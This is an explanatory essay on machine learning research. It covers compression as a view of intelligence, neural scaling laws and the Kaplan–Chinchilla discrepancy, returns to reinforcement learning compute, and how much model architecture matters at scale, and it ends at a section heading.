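X helps compress Y through the structure they share. If X contains novels in French and English, and Y is a list of sentences with their translations, the vocabulary and grammar learned from X allow Y to be described in fewer bits. A compressor that finds all the shared structure gets as much help from X as possible. The ideal compressor would use the shortest program that produces the data, whose length is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Sutskever treated a large neural network as a practical substitute, in which gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters, replaces a search through programs.

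The argument explains why unlabelled data can help, and it fits what happened with language models, but it doesn't guarantee that such data will help a real network. The ideal compressor has unlimited compute, and finding the shared structure may take far more compute than a real network has. The argument also doesn't show how much of X is relevant, or whether the model will use what it has learned when given a task.

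CompressARC, a small program from *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), provides a more direct test because it has no pretraining. It starts each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with random parameters and only that puzzle as data, then looks for a short description of the whole puzzle, in which the missing answer may be anything. The description consists of random noise, a neural network that turns the noise into colour probabilities for every cell, and corrections where the network's predictions are wrong.

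Training minimises the number of bits needed to steer the noise away from pure randomness plus the number needed to correct the known cells. The missing cells add nothing to this total, so the network fills them in with whatever follows from the pattern it has found. After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, its best guesses for those cells are the answer. The total leaves out the network's own parameters, so it only approximates a full description length.

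CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, with two guesses at each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, notes that it uses only gradient descent, with no branching search. An earlier attempt to solve the puzzles by minimum description length, *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), instead refined models from a class that people had defined.

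The result shows that training a network to compress can produce some ability without a large body of data. But Liao and Gu built much of the knowledge into the architecture, designing it so that recolouring, rotating or reflecting a puzzle changes the output in the same way. They also added operations that shift a pattern by one pixel or carry it along a direction, and used the public training puzzles to improve the design. A standard image network trained separately on each puzzle's examples solved 0.75% of the puzzles. It differed from CompressARC in both architecture and training objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much either contributed. A brute-force search through rules solved 40% of a different set of puzzles, and by the end of 2024 a large language model had reached 87.5%.

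Better compression can also come with less ability. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained small language models on the same ten billion tokens of books and varied only how much text the model could see at once. Scores on questions without supporting text peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then fell, while prediction of ordinary text kept improving up to about 8,192. One explanation is that a model can predict a name either by remembering a fact or by finding the name a few pages earlier. Both lower the loss, but only remembering helps with questions that come without supporting text. The test questions were short, which may have favoured short windows, and the largest model had only 750 million parameters. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that loss alone determines what a model can do.

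### Can a good compressor be a bad predictor?

The usual objection to identifying intelligence with compression is that gzip compresses text without understanding any of it. It replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, which reduces Wikipedia to a third of its size. A defender can reply that gzip is a poor compressor and that getting from 32% of the original size to 8% requires knowledge of grammar and facts. That reply makes understanding a matter of degree, which seems fair, but it assumes that every excellent compressor also predicts well.

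To turn a compressor into a predictor, one adds each possible next symbol to the text, compresses the result, and gives more probability to symbols that add fewer bits. Delétang and colleagues used this method with gzip to generate the right half of each row of an image from the left half, and the results were much noisier than Chinchilla's. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, point out that the method introduces an error at every step. Suppose each symbol is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Compressed lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the recovered weights are powers of two and can't match that ratio. If the predictor assigns equal odds, it wastes about 0.03 bits per symbol, or nearly 30,000 bits over a million symbols.

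Mazor and colleagues prove that converting a compressor into a predictor works properly if the compressor preserves alphabetical order, meaning that texts earlier in the alphabet get earlier codewords. Predicting the next token requires the total probability of all texts that begin with a given prefix. An order-preserving code places the codewords for these texts next to each other, so two quick searches can find where the block begins and ends. The resulting predictor is as close to the best possible loss as the compressor is to the best possible length. In the other direction, arithmetic coding turns a predictor into an order-preserving compressor and adds at most two bits.

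Without that condition, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose each document consists of a long scrambled string followed by the short random password that generated it. A compressor that has the whole document can store the password alone and regenerate the rest. A predictor that processes the document from left to right can't work out the password from the scrambled string, so nearly every bit of the string has to be encoded. Mazor and colleagues prove that there are data for which a fast compressor is perfect while every fast predictor uses too many bits, by an amount proportional to the length of the text.

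Ordinary text is not designed to defeat predictors, so the theorem doesn't make gzip's failures inevitable. It does show that language modelling is equivalent to only one kind of compression. Prediction is also only part of intelligence on Hutter's own account, since AIXI has to plan actions as well as make forecasts.

### What an observer with limited compute can learn

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, is an odd measure of learning. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, starting with little more than the rules and a training algorithm. Both are short, so its trained network also has a short description, and by this measure it learned almost nothing, even though it plays better than any human. The same problem arises with a cryptographic random number generator, because a short program produces its output but no fast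 algorithm can tell that output from coin tosses.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, respond by limiting the observer's compute. They define the data's "epiplexity" as the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within that limit. This is the structure the observer can learn. The remaining information, which looks random to the observer, is time-bounded entropy.

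A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss is 6 bits per token over the first million tokens, 4 over the second million and 3 from then on. The excess over the final loss is 3 million bits for the first million tokens and 1 million for the second, so the model has learned about 4 million bits of structure. The estimate is near zero for a file of random passwords, because the loss never falls, and for a sentence repeated a million times, because the loss falls almost at once.

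On this view, computation can create information worth learning. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on and off, and moving shapes called gliders emerge. An observer with unlimited compute could simulate everything from the rule alone, but one with limited compute does better to learn what gliders are and how they move. Its model may therefore contain more than the program that generated the data. This helps explain how text written by a model, or games that a program plays against itself, can be useful training data.

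Finzi and colleagues also report that ordering the same data in some ways made the training loss worse but improved results on unfamiliar tasks. A model that compresses the data less well can therefore generalise better, because the harder ordering makes it learn more reusable structure. They don't claim that high epiplexity guarantees success on a particular task, since a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to it. But if they are right, intelligence shouldn't be equated with the total length of the code, and the part of that length that describes reusable structure is a better candidate.

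### Are the best rules short or loose?

François Chollet objects that the shortest account of the past may omit details needed in an uncertain future. Human concepts seem to keep more detail than an efficient code would. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2025) compared the categories people used in classic psychology experiments with clusters in language models' representations of the same words. Its score combined how compactly a set of categories describes the items with how much meaning is lost by grouping them. The models balanced the two more efficiently, but they captured finer distinctions less well, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. People also use concepts to act and to talk to one another, and a code that is inefficient for a list of words may be efficient for those purposes. The study does not establish whether copying the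 human pattern would make a model more capable.

Bennett argues for choosing the "weakest" rule rather than the shortest, meaning the one that rules out the least while still doing what is required. Unlike length, weakness depends on what a rule allows, not on how it is written. Suppose a delivery robot has made three successful trips, all through the north door. "Use the north door" is a short rule. "Use any door that is open" is longer but weaker, and it still works if someone locks the north door.

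In Bennett's tests on binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rule led to a rate of successful generalisation 110% to 500% higher than choosing the shortest. He thinks short rules often work because a system with a limited vocabulary adapts better if it reserves short expressions for loose, widely useful rules. Shortness would then be a result of a rule's usefulness rather than the reason for it. Weakness also depends on the language used to state the rules, so it's still necessary to choose a good language, and binary arithmetic is a very narrow test of the two principles.

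## What does more compute buy?

A language model's loss measures how well it compresses text, so researchers can measure the effect of extra training compute by how far the loss falls. The fall is regular enough that they can often predict it from much smaller training runs. It is harder to predict what a model can do at a given loss.

### The scaling-law formula

A scaling law for training compute usually has this form:

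L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "For lunch she had", so even a perfect model would often give the actual next word a low probability. The rest of the loss, a × C^(−b), is reducible.

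Suppose b is 0.1 and the reducible loss is 1 bit per token. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which removes about a fifth of it. Another tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remainder, leaving 0.63 bits. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times the compute. If b were 0.2, halving it would take only 32 times the compute.

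When b is 0.1, lowering the constant a by a fifth therefore has the same effect as using about ten times as much compute, whatever the budget. Improving the exponent b helps more as budgets grow.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text.

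Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The loss followed power laws in parameters, data and compute. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Their formula had no term for irreducible loss, although they noted that the curve must eventually flatten. Varying the model's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

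"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the amount of compute. By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained GPT-3 and several even larger models on about 300 billion tokens each.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that parameters and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. The finding came from over 400 models trained at DeepMind. The researchers tested it by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of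 tests, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 points higher than Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier result mainly on how Kaplan's team had reduced the size of the parameter adjustments during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the earlier result and then correcting one possible cause of the error at a time. Their first reproduction gave an exponent of 0.86 for model size. This fell to 0.70 when they counted the compute used by the model's final layer, which Kaplan's team had left out. The omission distorted the compute count most for the smallest models.

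Kaplan's team had also started every run with a long warm-up, in which the adjustments grow gradually, so small models had to read more text than they needed to finish it. Shortening the warm-up brought the exponent to 0.60, and fixing the cause that Hoffmann's team suspected brought it only a little further, to 0.57. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size then gave about 0.5, with or without that fix. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also trace most of the discrepancy to uncounted parameters and small models. Errors at the small end of a fitted line change its slope, which makes extrapolating from it risky.

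Chinchilla's own formula had an error too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the program that fitted it had stopped too early, and the result implied 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. They reconstructed the data from a chart and obtained:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The loss here is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For Gopher, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.182 nats, of which 0.132 comes from having too little text. For Chinchilla, it gives 0.157 nats, split almost evenly between the two terms. If parameters and text grow in the best proportion, the formula implies that b is about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

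The original fit put the irreducible loss at 1.69 nats rather than 1.82. That difference is most of Chinchilla's estimated reducible loss, so estimates of how much further loss can fall are uncertain.

### Why does the loss follow a power law?

One theory starts from the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways the data vary once a model has discarded what doesn't matter for its task. When a smooth curve is approximated with straight segments, halving the length of each segment shrinks the gaps between curve and segments to a quarter, and the squared error to a sixteenth. This takes twice as many segments for a curve, four times as many patches for a surface, and 2^d times as many pieces in d dimensions. If the number of pieces is proportional to the number of parameters, N, the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

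Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, confirmed this on artificial tasks whose dimension they controlled, and found supporting evidence in image classifiers. For language models, the observed exponent implied about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90. This doesn't refute the theory, which allows the loss to fall faster than the formula predicts, but it means the theory fails to predict the exponent for language models. The theory implies that the data and the task set the exponent, unless an architecture finds a representation with fewer dimensions.

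*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead that models learn separate skills and facts, starting with those they use most often. If the frequency of skill number k is proportional to k^(−(1 + α)), then after a model has learned n skills, the loss due to the rest is proportional to n^(−α). If α is 1, the tenth skill is a hundredth as common as the first, and learning twice as many skills roughly halves the remaining loss. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss follows a power law in model size with exponent α.

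Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on some tokens fell suddenly at a certain model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting this second group of tokens takes several skills, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute.

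This theory also implies that the data determine the exponent. A better architecture might fit each skill into fewer parameters, which would lower the constant a but leave the exponent unchanged. The theory predicts an exponent of α / (1 + α) for data, or 0.26 if α is 0.348, but Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, although some build on others.

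*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes this scaling to the model's geometry. A model represents more features than its internal vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. For a wide range of feature frequencies, the interference and the resulting loss are inversely proportional to the vectors' width. If depth grows in step with width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for model size, close to the 0.348 in the Chinchilla refit. On this account, the exponent depends more on how models pack information than on the statistics of language.

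*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the scaling exponent for training limited by the amount of text, using measured properties of that text. Words far apart are only weakly correlated, so a model needs a lot of text to distinguish these correlations from chance. With more text, it can use context from further back. The exponent is γ/(2β), where γ describes how fast the next token becomes more predictable with longer context, and β describes how fast correlations weaken with distance.

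This gives an exponent of 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and the loss of small transformers fell at about those rates. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures share an exponent and differ only in the constant, while shallow networks do worse. They don't rule out an undiscovered architecture with a better exponent. Their experiments covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, so the claim that the data sets the exponent is well supported at that scale but untested at the scale of today's largest models.

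### How can a small fall in loss bring a large gain in ability?

By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla did much better on tests. One reason is that a valuable skill may affect very few tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and a model that can't add has ten bits of extra loss on each. Learning to add would lower its average loss by only 0.0001 bits. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers calculated the loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

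Small improvements in accuracy per step produce large improvements on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a task of 50 independent steps about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. If a single token decides a step, raising the probability of the correct token from 90% to 99% lowers the model's loss on that token by only about 0.14 bits.

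Benchmarks also have thresholds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ rises from 0 to 1. When the slope is 2, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, and a model one unit above it scores 88%. A steady rise in capability therefore looks like a sudden jump on any one benchmark. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that after a gain of this size, a model can complete tasks that take people 7.6 times as long.

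Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different scale. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and a record 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). These gains don't measure the return to compute alone, because developers also improved their data and methods.

### What does compute for reinforcement learning buy?

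For reinforcement learning, researchers usually measure the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It can't exceed 100%, so the curve must level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) and B is 1. Its pass rate is 33% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 45% after 10,000, 57% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million.

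Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the second half. Across more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they found that some training choices changed only how fast the model improved, while others changed the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the final layer, for example, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training problems, so a ceiling in one run is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

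Developers could at first increase compute for reinforcement learning cheaply. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor between two versions of xAI's Grok. Such increases soon become expensive, because two tenfold increases from 3.75% would bring reinforcement learning to 3.75 times the compute used for pretraining.

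Training can raise a model's pass rate without widening the range of problems it can solve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematics. The models became more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but often solved fewer problems when allowed 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task that the 14-billion-parameter model had rarely solved, training raised its first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and its success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Results outside mathematics improved on some tests and worsened on others, often in opposite directions for the two models.

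Cheng and colleagues suggest that much of the effect comes from changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. After training, the larger model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 attempts by the original model. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also found that fitted curves predicted later progress well for some combinations of training problems and tests and poorly for others. The accurate forecast by Khatri and colleagues was for new problems of the same type as the training problems, so it doesn't show that ability in other fields is equally predictable.

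### Diminishing returns and the supply of text

Any power law with a fixed exponent gives diminishing returns. By the refitted formula, three tenfold increases in compute from Chinchilla's budget would lower the reducible loss from 0.157 nats to 0.104, 0.069 and then 0.046. Each increase takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by about a third less. Gains in ability need not shrink at the same rate, because later increases may bring the rare skills and reliability that long tasks require.

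More compute can't lower a model's loss below the irreducible loss, but nobody knows how close models are to that limit. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports that two very large models, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3, compress a difficult collection of texts to almost the same size, 0.54 and 0.55 bits per byte. According to the paper, estimating the entropy of language accurately with such models would currently take too much compute.

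The supply of text may run short sooner. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. If a developer had only 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for DeepSeek V3, the data term in the refitted formula would stay at about 0.03 nats however large the model became. Many developers need even more text than the rule suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

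Training on the same text repeatedly helps only up to a point. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory of separate skills and assumes that repetition creates no new rare skills. If only three documents use an obscure programming language, training on them ten times doesn't provide a fourth example. On this view, the number of skills a model can learn depends on both its size and the amount of distinct text it trains on.

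Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) states that limits on the quantity and quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. According to the paper, progress in 2025 would have been faster with more good internet text, but reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. Reinforcement learning depends less on existing text when a verifier lets a model learn from its own successful attempts. Computation can also create data worth learning from, as Finzi and colleagues argued.

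Forethought's other main reply is that better learning algorithms could need much less data. The same learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. If an algorithm could learn from as few examples as a person does, the shortage of text would matter far less.

No such algorithm exists yet for language models, and Forethought concedes several difficulties. Skills gained through reinforcement learning still seem to have limited transfer, so developers may have to build training problems for each kind of work. Text written by models is often less useful for training than text written by people. Developers have improved data largely by filtering human writing and paying experts for demonstrations. Once models surpass the experts, the models will have to produce better examples themselves, and Forethought expects this to slow progress but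 not stop it.

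## Does architecture matter once models are large?

Kaplan's team found that changing a transformer's ratio of width to depth hardly affected its loss, and several theories of scaling laws imply that the data determine the exponent. These results suggest that architecture matters little once a model is large, but whether that's true depends on how a better design helps.

### Three ways in which architecture can matter

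One architecture may need, say, a quarter of the compute another needs to reach the same performance at every scale. It may instead have a steeper scaling exponent, so its lead grows with compute. Or it may be able to compute something the other can't at any size.

Suppose an old architecture's loss above the irreducible level is C^(−0.1) + 0.05 bits per token, where C is compute as a multiple of some starting budget. The 0.05 comes from problems that this architecture can't solve at any size. The first of three new designs cuts the compute needed for any given loss by a factor of four, the second raises the exponent from 0.1 to 0.12, and the third can solve the problems that the old architecture can't. The table gives each design's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old architecture's compute would have to grow to match it.

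| Compute (C) | Constant saving | Steeper exponent | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 1 million | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 63 | 158 |

The fourfold saving accounts for 38% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale, when compute has grown tenfold, as in the earlier example, but only 6% when compute has grown a billionfold. It still saves $750 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion, but a laboratory without it can catch up by buying four times as many chips. The gain from a steeper exponent keeps growing as compute increases. With the new ability, the old architecture could never match the new one beyond about 10^13 times the starting budget, however much compute it used.

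### Small changes to the transformer

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in the same software at Google. Their baseline had 223 million parameters, and nearly every variant had about the same number of parameters or used about the same number of operations. They pretrained each model on about 34 billion tokens, then tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering.

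Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested didn't help. Those that did were mostly small, such as a different formula for the function applied between layers, added parameters, slowed the model down, or came from inventors who had used the same software as the team. One small change, SwiGLU, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, did about four times as many operations as the baseline and ended with a loss of 2.053. The team tried 25 other configurations of it, and none matched the baseline. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the rebuilt versions, and all six who replied confirmed they were correct.

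*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. Every model was trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings and scored on 12 tests. The baseline averaged 48.3%, and three runs with different random seeds ranged from 48.2% to 48.5%. Six changes looked better than the baseline and six looked worse, but 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm. After a correction for this, two improvements and five deteriorations remained. The larger improvement was 0.9 points.

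Making the baseline 2.5 times as large added only 1.6 points, so small gains from architecture are not negligible. Zhao and colleagues retested seven promising changes at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They ran the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they were. The ranking also changed with size, and the change that did best in the smaller model came sixth in the larger one.

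Both studies kept the training settings fixed, which favours a baseline that already works well with those settings. The 2026 baseline also included SwiGLU and another of the few changes that had helped in 2021. The studies therefore show that most proposed tweaks to a well-developed design do little, and that the useful ones usually bring modest savings. They don't show what would happen if someone replaced the design altogether.

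### Different architectures for text

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten architectures, some quite unlike a standard transformer. They trained over 100 models, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same text for the same number of steps. They then fitted a line to each architecture's results, where a steeper slope means faster improvement with compute.

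The standard transformer had the steepest slopes, 0.54 for pretraining and 0.28 for later tests. The Evolved Transformer, which was designed by an automated search, had slopes of 0.44 and 0.22. At the second-smallest size, it scored 66.2 on the language-understanding test SuperGLUE and the transformer scored 65.3, but at the largest size it scored 78.3 and the transformer scored 81.5. The Performer, which replaces attention (the operation that lets each position draw on the others) with an approximation that needs less compute, had slopes of 0.25 and 0.05. A researcher who tested only small models could pick a design that falls behind at larger sizes.

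The slopes are rough, because each was estimated from a handful of model sizes and every architecture was trained under the same protocol. Tay and colleagues admit that they scaled up their largest Switch Transformer poorly, which helps explain its low slope of 0.23. The Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Developers have since used mixtures of experts in very large models, including DeepSeek V3.

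The same experiment also provides evidence that architecture affects more than loss. Three of the models reached the same pretraining loss, 1.61, but their SuperGLUE scores differed widely. The standard transformer scored 78.3, compared with 68.0 for the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, and 58.9 for the MLP-Mixer, which mixes positions in a fixed pattern. Tay and colleagues point out that these tasks usually require comparing one piece of text with another, which convolutional models, for example, are poorly equipped to do.

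Zhao and colleagues found a more extreme case when they replaced the softmax in attention, a formula that makes each position's weights on other positions add up to 1, with one that sets each weight separately. The change raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the average test score by 16 points. The close relationship between compression and test scores that Huang and colleagues reported may therefore hold only among fairly similar architectures.

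Newer recurrent models are a stronger challenge to the transformer. Like the LSTM, they carry a running summary forward, but they compute it in a way that lets training process many tokens at once. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared one of these models, xLSTM, with transformers in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had a lower loss than transformers trained with the same compute, and this held across almost five orders of magnitude of compute.

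When models were the best size for their compute budget, transformers and xLSTMs with the same number of parameters had about the same loss. The xLSTMs did better because they could be larger for the same compute. Attention compares every position with the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. An xLSTM updates a running summary instead, and that work only doubles. When Beck and colleagues used longer passages, the best size for a transformer therefore shrank, while the best size for an xLSTM hardly changed. The saving seems to depend more on the length of the text than on the size of the budget.

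Several of the researchers work for NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. They compared xLSTM with an older transformer design, Llama 2's, and measured loss. In Tay's experiment, models with equal loss had unequal scores, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a different architecture will be better at tasks. A model that keeps a running summary of fixed size is particularly likely to have trouble when a question depends on one exact detail from much earlier.

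### Can data replace a built-in bias?

Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which isn't always true. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the example of a QR code, where knowing that one square is black is little help in predicting the colour of the next. Attention makes a weaker assumption, so it has to learn more from data. Many researchers therefore expected vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, to overtake convolutional networks once they were trained on enough images.

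Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They pretrained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Their best network reached 90.4% accuracy after about 110,000 processor core-hours of pretraining. They estimated that one vision transformer would need 120,000 core-hours to reach 90.2% and another 130,000 to reach 90.3%. The comparison slightly favours the NFNets, whose designers had optimised them for the type of chip used.

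Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for "a sensibly designed model". They define this in a footnote as a model that is expressive enough and lets the training signal pass through it stably, so their conclusion applies to models that have already had a good deal of design work. Choosing among sensible designs can still reduce training time and model size by a constant factor. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports that a hybrid of convolution and attention almost matched an NFNet's best result with half the training time and half the parameters.

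In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tested plain networks whose architecture has almost no built-in knowledge of images. These networks connect every pixel to every unit, so rearranging the pixels of all the images in the same way would not affect their performance. Without pretraining, the best of them correctly classified 75% of the images in a simple ten-category test, compared with 93% for a small convolutional network. After pretraining on 12 million other images, a plain network reached 94%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, it reached 43%. Averaging its answers over 100 crops of each image raised this to 52%. The convolutional network scored 70% on ImageNet without pretraining, although it used higher-resolution images.

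Without the bias, the plain networks still improved with scale, with error falling as a power law, but they needed more data. The best use of ten times the compute was to train a network 2.2 times as large on about 4.5 times as many images, whereas the Chinchilla rule for transformers increases both by about 3.2 times. The plain networks also depended heavily on augmentation, which means flipping, cropping and blending the training images. One pretrained on 12 million images without augmentation did worse on the ten-category test than one trained with augmentation on only the test's own training images. Augmentation shows the network that a flipped or shifted cat is still a cat, so here people had put the knowledge into the data instead of the architecture.

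### Built-in symmetry

If you rotate a scene of colliding blocks, their motion rotates with it. An "equivariant" network has this symmetry built in, so its predictions always rotate with its input. An ordinary network has to learn from examples that the laws of motion are the same in every direction.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one. Both predicted the next positions of three to ten simulated objects as they fell and collided. When training examples were scarce, the equivariant model did better, but the ordinary one could close the gap by training on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the examples. When examples were plentiful, the equivariant model had a lower error at every compute budget from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP. Its error was lower by a similar factor each time, which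 is consistent with equivariance reducing the compute needed by a constant factor.

In practice, the saving may be smaller or absent. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two of their models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, and the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. They expected better software to narrow the difference.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry*, found a larger effect in models that predict the forces between atoms. Equivariant models had better scaling exponents than ordinary ones, and the equivariant models with more detailed geometric representations had the best. This is direct evidence against the view that the data alone set the exponent, at least in a field with an exact and known symmetry. Sharma and Kaplan's theory, in which the exponent improves when the data can vary in fewer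 independent ways, may explain the advantage of equivariant models. A model that treats all rotations of a molecule as one case has fewer variations to learn. However, this wouldn't explain the differences among the equivariant models, since all of them treat rotations this way.

Language has no known symmetry as exact as rotation, so these results don't transfer to it directly. They are more relevant to the claim that a large language model can replace specialised networks in every field. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on tables, molecules, graphs and other structured data, and found that researchers who tried language models often added specialised parts again. In protein modelling, some added a code for the molecule's three-dimensional shape. The review also cites an experiment in which changing how a graph's connections were written as text changed a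 language model's accuracy by 5 to 62 points, depending on the task. One person selected the papers, so the review may have missed counterexamples.

Models can learn symmetries that aren't built into their architecture. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that a model's size, data or training method can matter more than its architecture for how well it learns symmetries. In every kind of model it tested, the symmetries held less well on new images than on the training images.

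### What a transformer can't compute in one pass

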